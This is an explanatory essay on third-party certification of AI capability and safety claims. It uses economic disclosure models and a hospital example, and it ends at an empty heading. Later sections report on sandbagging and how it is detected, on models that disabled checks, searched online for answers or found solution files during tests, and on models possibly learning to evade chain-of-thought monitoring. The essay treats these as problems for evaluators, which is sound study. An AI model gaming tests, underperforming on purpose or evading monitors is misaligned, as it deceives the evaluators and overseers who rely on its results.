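# Third-party certification of AI capability and safety claims: what certifiers reveal, what they withhold, and how to make them credible

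## What a certifier does and why a developer's own word is not enough

A third-party certifier is someone other than a product's developer or its audience who inspects evidence about the product and publishes a statement for people who cannot inspect it themselves. The certificate is whatever the certifier publishes, whether a pass mark, a grade, a score or a full report. This is an old practice in other fields, where laboratories test electrical appliances, agencies grade bonds, and engineers report on land before a builder buys it. AI developers have begun to hire certifiers or give them access because customers and governments want to know what a model can do and whether it is safe, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

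A hypothetical developer offers a hospital an AI model that answers staff's questions about medicines, and claims the model is safe to deploy there. The developer has a good deal of private information, meaning facts that one side of a bargain has and the other lacks. It knows how often the model got a dose wrong in the developer's tests, which faults its engineers fixed and which they gave up on. The hospital has a sales presentation and perhaps a trial account. A trial is useful, but an error that occurs once in 50,000 answers has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a trial of 5,000 answers.

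*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with several dozen contributors, points out that public information rarely shows under what conditions a developer ran a test, whether the result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some contributors have an interest in that conclusion because they work for organisations that would do the auditing, but the hospital would face the same difficulty even if they had not taken part.

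### Cheap talk

Suppose, for example, that a model's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For the hospital, quality means how safely the model does its job. The developer knows the number, but buyers know only the distribution and pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, justify this price by assuming that two identical buyers bid against each other. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) uses nearly the same set-up for used cars, with a motor-vehicle office as the certifier.

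Without other information, buyers pay 0.5 for every model. A developer whose model is worth 0.9 then receives 0.4 less than it is worth, while one whose model is worth 0.1 receives 0.4 more.

The developer whose model is worth 0.9 cannot get that price just by announcing it. If buyers paid whatever number a developer announced, every developer would announce 1. Their models would still be worth 0.5 on average, and buyers who noticed this would go back to paying 0.5. Economists call such an announcement cheap talk, meaning a claim that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check.

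Cheap talk can convey some information even when the speaker and listener have different interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the founding model, in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver whose interests differ from the sender's. The sender ends up reporting only which of several bands the truth lies in. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain that talk can convey everything when interests coincide and nothing when they are directly opposed. The developer and the hospital are between these extremes, since both would suffer if a patient were poisoned and a lawsuit followed. If the developer's engineer warns against using the model for children's doses, the hospital has good reason to believe her, because the warning may cost the developer a sale. The hospital has much less reason to believe a claim that the model is "safe to deploy".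 In the numerical example, even a report of a band would convey nothing, because every developer wants the highest price whatever its quality and would therefore claim the top band.

The damage can go beyond unfair prices, because developers with good models may withdraw them from sale. Pollrich and Strausz work in the tradition of George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market, in which a seller may prefer to keep the good. If a developer in the example could get 60 per cent of a model's quality by keeping it for its own use, then at a price of 0.5, developers with models above 0.83 would withdraw them. The average quality of the remaining models would be 0.42, so buyers would pay only that much. Developers with models above 0.69 would then withdraw, and the price would fall to 0.35. This would continue until nothing worth having was left on sale, even though every model was worth more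 to a buyer than to its developer. Brundage and colleagues expect something similar in AI, based on theory rather than measurement, because careful developers bear the cost of safety work while careless ones can make similar claims for less.

### Hard evidence

Hard evidence is evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot forge. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of a landowner who buys an engineer's report on whether her plot is stable enough to build on. She can choose whether to show the report to builders, but she cannot change its contents.

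Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes hard evidence and cheap talk as the two extremes of a continuum, and a developer's published test results lie somewhere between them. A company that invents a score risks a fraud suit and a leak by its own staff, so a score is harder evidence than a general description such as "safe". But the company can mislead without inventing anything. It can run ten tests and publish four, or choose the settings that make the model look best, and the hospital will not know. A certifier that runs or watches the tests removes some of that freedom.

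*An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to outside evaluators and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company is explaining its own decisions about what to withhold, and the commercial reason deserves some suspicion. The security reason is harder to dismiss, because the public would not benefit from a detailed account of the biological-weapons scenarios a developer uses to test its model.

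The hospital cannot check the certifier's statement either. A certificate is therefore worth more than the developer's claim only if the certifier would lose something by misreporting and the audience knows what the certifier committed to publish.

### The order of moves

Economists model certification as a game with a fixed sequence of moves. The version below is close to Pollrich and Strausz's, with a developer in place of the seller.

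1. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, which is its policy on what it publishes for each result it may find.
2. The developer, knowing its model's quality, decides whether to apply.
3. If the developer applies, the certifier inspects the model and collects the fee.
4. The certifier publishes what the rule prescribes, which may be nothing.
5. The audience forms a belief from what it sees and from what it does not see, and acts on it. A buyer names a price, a hospital signs or declines, a regulator grants a licence.

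The certifier's disclosure rule strongly affects the price of each model. Suppose that certification is free and that every developer applies. If the certifier publishes exact quality, a model of quality 0.9 sells for 0.9. If it publishes only whether a model reaches 0.6, every model that passes sells for 0.8, the average of the range from 0.6 to 1, and every model that fails sells for 0.3. Compared with exact disclosure, this rule benefits a developer whose model is at 0.61 and hurts one whose model is at 0.95.

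The average price is 0.5 under either rule (four models in ten at 0.8 and six at 0.3), so certification has so far only moved money between developers. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) concludes from a similar economic model that a profitable certification industry is not by itself evidence that certificates make anyone else better off. Certificates benefit others when they change what somebody does. Suppose the developer gives its model away, but supervising it costs the hospital 0.6 in staff time. Without certification, the hospital expects a quality of 0.5 and turns down every model, including the four in ten worth taking. With a pass mark of 0.6, it takes those four and gains an average of 0.2 on each.

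If the certifier charges a fee and the certificate shows a model's exact quality, applying is worthwhile for the developer when that quality minus the fee is at least the price of an uncertified model. That price depends on which other developers chose not to apply and on what buyers infer from that choice.

Buyers can interpret a missing report in very different ways. Suppose the landowner's plot has a three-quarters chance of being stable, and that stable land is worth 1 and unstable land nothing. If builders assume that she has bought the report and would show them a good one, she gets a price of 0 when she shows nothing. If they assume that she never bought it, she gets 0.75. Similarly, a hospital that sees no certificate can't tell whether the developer never applied or applied and hid the result. When an audience treats silence as bad news, developers come under pressure to disclose,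 a process that economists call unraveling.

The models differ on whether a seller can hide a result. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, the seller cannot hide a certificate once the certifier has produced it. In *How to Sell Hard Information*, the seller sees the result before deciding whether to pay for its release, and the market cannot tell an untested asset from one whose result was hidden.

They also differ on what the seller knows at the outset. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies certifiers who find out what informed parties know and then choose how much of it to reveal. The running example follows Lizzeri in assuming that the developer knows its product's quality, which is a generous assumption for AI. Brundage and colleagues point to limits on how well developers can understand or anticipate the risks of their own systems, and the hospital's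 supplier may not know how its model handles a rare drug interaction. Inspection would then inform the developer as well as the hospital, and a developer that avoided inspection might not be hiding anything.

### Evaluation, audit, rating, certification

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. An assessment may involve either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

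Certification in the narrow sense checks a product or a firm against a given standard and awards or refuses a badge, while a rating puts the result on a scale. The examples in *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) suggest that the line between the two is not sharp. Credit rating agencies use around twenty steps from AAA down to C, the American Energy Star label for appliances has three possible outcomes, and ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, has two. The body that writes a standard does not always do the checking. The International Organization for Standardization wrote ISO 9001, and the big accounting firms are among those that sell certification against it.

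A certifier sees evidence that its audience cannot see and passes on some part of it. The term covers evaluators, auditors, rating agencies and certification bodies. For the hospital's model, an evaluator would count the wrong doses, and an auditor would find out whether the developer followed its own procedure after a tester reported a wrong dose. A rating agency might award a B, and a certification body would grant or refuse its seal. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) mention in *Coarse Grades* that Underwriters Laboratory issues pass/fail labels to participating firms and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. An AI evaluator's long report reveals far more than such a label, but it raises the same questions about who pays for it and what its writer left out.

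Some outsiders who test models are not certifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by the assessor's own methods, and supplying expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. If the developer hires a pharmacologist to fill a gap in its testing team and she reports only to the developer, the hospital can't distinguish her findings from the developer's own claims.

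### Who assesses AI in 2026

Non-profit evaluators are the most prominent group. They include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, Transluce, Palisade Research and Redwood Research (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Among commercial testers, Accenture's AI business Faculty is working with Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Benchmark operators, such as Epoch AI, maintain standard sets of problems and publish models' scores on them. The main government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024, under earlier names, they ran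 their first joint pre-release test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (FedScoop, *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*). Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes' testing with finding safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

Demand for outside evaluation rose in 2026, mainly because of safety incidents. AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites, and the heads of leading companies then committed to outside audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. On 29 September executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.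 California passed laws on evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. But the Frontier Model Forum finds that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely, and that there are no technical standards that would let a reader compare results from different assessors.

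## When developers disclose without being forced

Unraveling could make a disclosure law unnecessary, because developers with decent models would publish their evidence anyway. Two 1981 papers set out this argument, and most later research on disclosure is about when it fails.

### The unraveling argument

Suppose each developer in the running example, where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, can publish a full and honest report for free. If no developer published, every model would sell for 0.5, so every developer with a model above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once they had, the remaining models would be worth 0.25 on average, and buyers would pay only that for a model without a report. Developers with models between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish next, and the price of an unreported model would fall to 0.125. After ten rounds it would be below 0.001.

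Buyers can work out the end result of these rounds without watching them take place. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Shoppers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, shoppers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

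The argument holds even if the seller has no competitors and no reputation to protect. Grossman models the seller as a monopolist with a new product who will never deal with the buyer again, because he considered this the hardest case for honest disclosure. A hospital that finds only one developer offering what it needs is in a similar position to that buyer.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who holds several pieces of hard evidence about his product. Milgrom's proof compares averages. In the running example, a developer can always get a price equal to its model's quality by publishing, so no developer accepts less. Buyers whose beliefs are correct on average pay 0.5 on average, because that is the average quality. Since no model sells for less than its quality and the average price equals the average quality, no model can sell for more, and each sells for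 exactly its quality.

If this reasoning holds, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. But it depends on several assumptions:

- Publishing costs nothing, and developers cannot forge evidence.
- Buyers know that the developer has evidence.
- Buyers are sceptical enough to read silence as bad news.
- Everyone who sees the evidence agrees on what counts as good.

The order in which the parties act also matters. Koessler and Skreta (2019), in *Selling with evidence*, confirm that unraveling is the only outcome under certain conditions when sellers simply post a price, but show that it can fail when sellers may offer other contracts. In their example, a good product is worth 5 to one kind of buyer and 3 to another, while a poor product is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. All combinations are equally likely. If buyers knew the quality, a seller would earn 3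 from a good product and 1 from a poor one. If the seller instead offers a contract at a price of 3, with a rebate of 1 if it later fails to certify the product as good, buyers expect to pay 2.5. Both kinds sign, because the product is worth at least that much to them on average, and the seller of a poor product earns 2 instead of 1. A hospital would therefore do better to ask for the certificate before it signs than to accept a rebate if none arrives.

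### When certification costs money

Suppose that a full and honest certificate costs c, measured in the same units as quality. A developer with quality q keeps q − c if it certifies. If it doesn't, it gets the average quality of the models without certificates. Certifying is more attractive the better the model, so there is a cut-off t above which developers certify and below which they don't. The uncertified models are spread evenly between 0 and t and are worth t/2 on average. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

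t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If a perfect model is worth $1 million to a buyer and certification costs $100,000, then c is 0.1. Developers whose models have quality above 0.2 certify, and an uncertified model sells for $100,000 rather than nothing. If certification costs $250,000, only half of the developers certify, and at $500,000 none do. The size of the market matters as much as the fee, because a $100,000 fee deters every developer when a perfect model is worth only $150,000. A small clinic looking for a specialised tool might therefore find no certified products, and it would be wrong to conclude that all the available ones are bad.

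Developers can also end up worse off because certification exists. If certification costs 0.1, a developer whose model is worth 0.55 certifies and keeps 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 it would have received if nobody could certify. Refusing to certify would leave it with even less, because buyers would then pay it only 0.1.

A law requiring every developer to certify would make developers whose models are below 0.2 spend 0.1 each to reveal exactly how bad those models are. A hospital that rejects any model below 0.6 has little use for a certificate that distinguishes 0.05 from 0.15.

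A developer's decision to disclose also depends on what buyers can learn elsewhere. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, more disclosure by one party can lead another to disclose less, under some conditions. A developer with a good model expects outside information, such as a public benchmark score, to partly correct the low opinion buyers would form if it stayed silent, so it has less reason to pay for a certificate. Better outside information can therefore leave buyers worse off. For example, a hospital would lose if a rough public score displaced a detailed report on drug doses.

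### When the developer may have no evidence

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows its supplier holds evidence. In practice, it may not know whether anybody tested the AI model on children's doses. Ronald Dye published the standard model of this problem in 1985, using the example of company managers who may or may not have information for their investors.

Suppose that half of all developers have no evidence, that this has nothing to do with the quality of their models, and that they cannot prove it. Publishing is free again. Out of 100 developers, 50 have nothing to publish, and their models are worth 0.5 on average. Of the other 50, those with a result below some cut-off t hide it. There are 50t of them, with an average quality of t/2. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average over both. A developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between publishing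 and hiding, which means that this average must equal t:

(50 × 0.5 + 50t × t/2) / (50 + 50t) = t.

This simplifies to t² + 2t = 1, and the solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A developer with a model worth 0.1 gets 0.41 by saying nothing, and so does an honest developer with an untested model that is really worth 0.9.

For any other chance u that a developer has no evidence, the same steps give a cut-off of √u / (1 + √u).

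| Chance that a developer has no evidence | Developers with evidence publish above | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% |

Even if only one developer in a hundred lacks evidence, those with results in the bottom 9 per cent can stay silent and pass for developers who have none. A test that sometimes fails to give a clear answer has a similar effect. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller who knows that his product is poor keeps quiet, and the buyer can't tell his silence from an inconclusive finding.

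Milgrom recognised that his result requires the buyer to be able to check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and he left open what happens when the buyer can't. He did study a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. The salesman then reports his most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one.

That assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, whose scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and publishes the best four. Typical scores would be 0.91, 0.82, 0.73 and 0.64, an average of 0.77. A hospital that knows there were ten tests can infer that the other six average about 0.32, which brings the overall average back to 0.5. If the hospital believes there were only four tests, it will overestimate the model's average score by more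 than half. The number of tests is therefore worth publishing even when some of the results are withheld.

Developers might also choose not to test their systems. In the model they have no reason to avoid testing, because a free test whose result they can hide never harms them. But they might avoid it if they expected a court to hold known faults against them, or if the law required them to report what they found. A rule that penalizes developers only for faults they know about could therefore increase the number who truthfully have no results to disclose.

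### Do people read silence as bad news?

Even a hospital that knows the evidence exists has to draw the right conclusion from not seeing it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this with a simple laboratory game. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and the other then acted on what was or wasn't disclosed. The researchers also asked players what they believed about each other.

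Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure fell well short of complete unraveling. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. This suggests that senders hid bad news because they correctly expected receivers not to be sceptical enough.

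In the running example, suppose that half of all hospitals ignore a developer's silence and pay 0.5 for an unreported model, while the other half correctly infer what such models are worth on average. If reports were free, every developer below one-third would stay silent. Their models would be worth one-sixth on average, so the sceptical hospitals would pay one-sixth and the credulous ones three times that. A silent developer equally likely to meet either kind could therefore expect one-third. If only a quarter of hospitals were credulous, developers below 0.2 would still stay silent.

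Consumer markets show a similar pattern. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that when nutrition labelling is voluntary, good products carry labels and bad ones often don't, and that mandatory labels shift demand.

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment about AI itself, recruiting 330 people online and giving each thirty decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones, the "lemons", 15 per cent. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

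The researchers varied the number of bad systems (three, six or nine out of ten) and how much they disclosed about each system. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good systems with certainty. The researchers tested no disclosure and partial disclosure with each number of bad systems, using 50 participants per combination. They tested full disclosure only with nine bad systems, using 30 participants.

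| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra coins per ten decisions, partial disclosure | Extra coins per ten decisions, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36.4 | not run |
| 6 | 67% | 23.8 | not run |
| 9 | 25% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) | 91.4 |

Partial disclosure was worth about one extra correct answer in ten as long as bad systems were not too common. It had no clear effect on how often people used AI, but those who used it were better at avoiding bad systems. When nine out of ten systems were bad, a high score was a poor guide, because three of the four high-scoring systems were bad. Full disclosure was worth about three extra correct answers in ten. But participants who could see which system was good still handed over only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, and so lost an average of 147 coins each, equivalent to about five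 correct answers in thirty. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

The results are useful evidence on whether people can use a truthful label, but they don't show how people interpret a developer's silence, because the experimenters decided what to disclose and no seller had anything to hide. They also cast some doubt on the hope that experience will make buyers suitably sceptical. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad did not improve significantly over time. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

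A certificate that many buyers can't interpret also gives developers less reason to build something better. In *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model two competing AI providers. Each can offer a cheap, fast model or a more reliable one that is slower and costs more. The provider of the reliable model can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it, and the rest notice only that the model is slow.

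Suppose reliability is worth 0.5 to a user and the delay lowers the model's value by 0.1. If everyone understands the certificate, the reliable model has an advantage of 0.4. If only one user in five does, the average advantage is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1, which is zero, and the provider still has higher costs to cover. Zhang and colleagues show that both providers may then fall into what they call a quality trap, where they choose the cheap model even though users and providers together would be better off if one provider built the reliable one.

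The paper contains no data on how many users understand certificates, so we can't tell from it whether AI markets are in such a trap. Zhang and colleagues also point out that theirs is not a model of unraveling, because its users draw no conclusions from silence. But the paper identifies a problem that sceptical buyers alone would not solve. A hospital may be right to distrust an uncertified model and still be unable to tell a demanding certificate from an easy one.

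### When audiences want different things

Unraveling also requires all audiences to agree on which result is good. They more or less agree that a medicines model should be accurate, but they disagree about many capabilities. A model that is very good at finding security flaws in software is valuable to companies that want to protect their networks, but a regulator may want to restrict it because attackers could use it too.

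Suppose that this skill lies anywhere between 0 and 1, that customers pay a price equal to the skill they expect, and that publishing is free. A regulator restricts any model whose expected skill is above 0.7, and the restriction costs the developer 0.6. A developer that publishes a skill of 0.6 gets 0.6, while one that publishes a skill of 0.9 gets only 0.3 because its model is restricted.

Two very different groups now stay silent: developers whose models are too weak to impress customers and developers whose models are strong enough to worry the regulator. If customers pay s for a model without a report, the silent developers are those below s and those above 0.7. Their average skill must equal s:

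(s²/2 + 0.3 × 0.85) / (s + 0.3) = s, which gives s of about 0.47.

Only developers whose models have a skill between 0.47 and 0.7 publish. About 39 per cent of the silent models are above the regulator's line, with an average skill of 0.85, and the rest have an average skill of 0.24. Silence has no single worst interpretation, because the worst case is a useless model for a customer and a highly capable one for the regulator. The average skill of all the silent models is low enough that a regulator acting on averages would consider them harmless.

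A more cautious regulator could restrict every model that lacks a report. Developers could then no longer avoid restriction by withholding evidence, and all those with evidence would publish it as long as customers paid no more than 0.6 for a model without a report. But the policy would also restrict harmless models whose developers have no evidence, and under Dye's assumptions there may be many of those.

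Another solution is to let developers report separately to the regulator and to customers, because a single public report forces them to weigh one audience against the other. Developers with the least dangerous models report to the regulator first, and those with the most capable models report to customers first. The regulator can then treat silence as a sign of danger, and customers can treat it as a sign of weakness. Unraveling can work for both audiences, provided that neither report leaks to the other audience.

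Competitors also read what developers publish, and they may copy it. Suppose that a developer loses a fixed share of its model's value by publishing a detailed report, because rivals learn from it. If the share is 40 per cent, unraveling is still complete, because a developer at the cut-off keeps 60 per cent of its model's value by publishing and would get only half by staying silent.

If the share is 60 per cent, there are two possible outcomes. In the first, nobody publishes and buyers pay 0.5 for every model. Even the developer of a perfect model would keep only 0.4 by publishing, so everyone stays silent. In the second, buyers expect reports and treat a model without one as worthless, so everyone publishes, because keeping 40 per cent of the price is better than earning nothing. Every developer is worse off in the second outcome, so developers in such a market would have a common interest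 in discouraging customers from expecting detailed reports, even if they all had good models.

Besides copying, rivals might respond to a report that shows a large lead by giving up or by speeding up their own work. A developer that expects them to speed up has a reason to look less capable than it is, even if its customers would pay more knowing its true capability.

Attackers can read public reports too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the difficulty. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if both find it. If only one player learns where it is, her expected share rises from a half to three-quarters. If both learn, it stays at a half. The paper is about public advice from AI systems rather than certificates, but a report on the gaps in a model's safeguards could be just as useful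 to an attacker as to the hospital's security staff. The paper also describes a game in which partial disclosure helps the defender without helping the attacker, but full disclosure does not. That is a reason to consider publishing less than a full report, though a developer with something to hide could use the same argument.

In the example with the regulator, a developer whose model is at 0.9 gets 0.3 by publishing the truth and 0.47 by staying silent. It would get 0.7 if it could obtain a certificate for exactly 0.7. When a certifier runs the test, the developer can't easily fake a success, but a half-hearted attempt to bring out what the model can do may be enough to produce a failure.

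## Choosing a claim that can be verified

The developer in the running example told the hospital that its model was "safe to deploy". No certifier could test that statement as it stands, because it combines at least four claims: that the model can give correct doses, that it cannot help somebody make a poison, that its safeguards will stop a patient from talking it into recommending more opioids, and that the company investigates every wrong dose a customer reports, as its policy promises. Each claim needs different evidence, and a certifier that is sure of one may know very little about the others.

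### What each claim needs

A certifier can establish that a model can do a task by watching it do the task. For the hospital, the certifier would write dosage questions the model has never seen and count the right answers. One right answer shows that the model has some ability, and a few hundred questions show how reliable the model is.

To support the claim that a model cannot do something, the certifier needs a record of serious attempts that all failed, including who tried, with which tools and for how long.

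Safeguards are measures a developer adds to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse or running a filter that blocks certain answers. A developer that relies on them may admit that the model has a dangerous ability and claim only that users won't be able to use it. The evidence for this claim comes from attempts to get past the safeguards. The certificate has to describe who made those attempts, because an amateur's failure is weak evidence that a determined criminal would also fail.

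If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the tester still doesn't know whether it could. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the guardrails on a released model can obscure the true limits of its abilities. A certifier checking a claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs a version without guardrails. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version.

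Testing a model can't show whether its developer keeps its promises; checking that takes incident logs, training records and interviews with staff. METR thought well of several OpenAI practices, including extensive monitoring of the company's internal use of its models and a policy of not training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR also wanted assurance that models weren't just getting better at evading the monitoring. It considered this impossible to validate by testing a model before release, because validation requires deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

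### Why success proves more than failure

A model that solves a hard problem under fair conditions must be able to solve it, but a model that fails may still have the ability and not show it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build an economic theory on this asymmetry in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, where they say capabilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited".

Suppose that models have one of three levels of skill at finding security flaws. A level-3 model can produce a result of 1, 2 or 3, a level-2 model can produce 1 or 2, and a level-1 model can produce only 1. A result of 3 therefore proves that the model is at level 3, a result of 2 shows only that it is at level 2 or 3, and a result of 1 rules out nothing. This is hard evidence again, but in Bergemann and colleagues' theory the AI model chooses what to withhold, whereas so far only developers have had that choice.

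They also work out when testing helps someone decide how much freedom to give a model. In their example, alignment (how close the model's aims are to the decision-maker's) varies with ability. If more capable models are better aligned, the decision-maker does as well as if she had known everything from the start, because a poorly aligned model can't fake the ability that would earn it more freedom. If more capable models are worse aligned, testing doesn't help, because a dangerous model would imitate a weak one. She can then do no better than offer every model the same permissions.

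The theory is deliberately simple, but it resembles the earlier regulator example, in which a developer had a reason to let a test go badly.

Sometimes a certifier can replace the claim that a system cannot do something with a claim that is easier to verify. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from authorization, what others permit it to do. A certifier would find it very hard to establish that the medicines model is unable to alter a prescription, but could much more easily check that the hospital never gave the model access to the prescribing system.

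A model can also pass a test without having the skill being tested, either because it saw the questions during training, which testers call contamination, or because it cheated. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, issued guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It lists models that searched for the answers online, disabled checks they would have failed, or found solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can address these problems in fairly ordinary ways, by keeping the questions private, cutting off the internet where the task doesn't need it, and reading the transcripts. A model that breaks into the answer file has still shown that it can break into files, which would matter to a regulator concerned with hacking even if it didn't matter to the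 hospital.

### What a failed test may mean

When a model fails a test, the most common innocent explanation is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't do enough to bring out what the model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it reported this problem with a test of whether the model could take rare harmful actions that pre-release testing would miss. Anthropic judged the model "clearly under-elicited" on the task, which made it less confident in the result, and it had no other test of that ability ready. An outsider who saw only a low score could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

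A test result may also be wrong because of how the model was run. The company that runs a model for a tester may use a compressed copy or let it read less text at once. The International Network warns that such changes are hard to spot in average scores, and advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones and investigate large differences.

The remaining possibility is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a UK AI Security Institute report, says that models can sometimes sandbag when a user prompts them to, but that the institute had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. A developer could prompt a model to sandbag, or train it to do so without the prompt.

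The AI Security Institute has also tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in a game it describes in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the paper on the exercise, reports that changing the prompt did not reliably restore a sandbagging model's performance, but training the model on the task did, even with a single correct demonstration. Training sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

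That weakness matters less to a certifier than to someone investigating why a model first scored low. A certifier who wants to know what the model could do if misused can report its score after training. The method requires permission to train the model and a correct demonstration of the task, which may be hard to obtain for the most dangerous tasks.

### How to certify "cannot"

Because a certifier can't observe that a model is unable to do something, a careful certificate reports only that a given amount of effort failed. For example, it might state that two chemists and an engineer spent four weeks working with a version of the model without safeguards, were able to adjust its training, and never obtained a workable recipe.

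Readers need those details because effort varies so much. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Charnock and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to go undetected more often when testing periods are short and access is shallow.

For elicitation, the International Network's guidance recommends that evaluators divide their questions into a handful for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent that they don't look at until the final run. With 200 dosage questions, that might mean 5, 150 and 45. Without the unseen questions, a team could try fifty prompts on the same questions and report the result from whichever happened to score best.

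The split prevents exaggerated scores, so it mainly protects the reader of a "can" claim. It doesn't protect against a team that gave up after trying two prompts. A list of the settings the evaluators tried and discarded protects better against that, and the guidance tells evaluators to keep one.

A certifier can also argue that a model falls far short of a dangerous capability. If the model fails at much easier tasks, even after thorough elicitation, a moderate measurement error won't change the conclusion. METR used this kind of reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It called the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to two dangers: the automation of AI research and a model copying itself beyond human control. METR gave a wide range for its estimate of the model's ability. Its judgement also assumed no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture,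 its training incentives or what it had access to.

The margin below a danger threshold shrinks as models improve. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Anthropic's assessment of one of its models, reports that the model sped up a program 427-fold with an experimental set-up, on a task with a threshold of 100-fold. The post objects that Anthropic now bases its judgement about autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the post, Anthropic openly describes this as a grey zone in which it can no longer simply rule the danger out. A developer in that position would do better to seek a certificate for its safeguards.

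Some reassuring statements depend on a "cannot" claim. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment. A reviewer can check the first claim largely from Anthropic's records, but it is reassuring only if the second is true.

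### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

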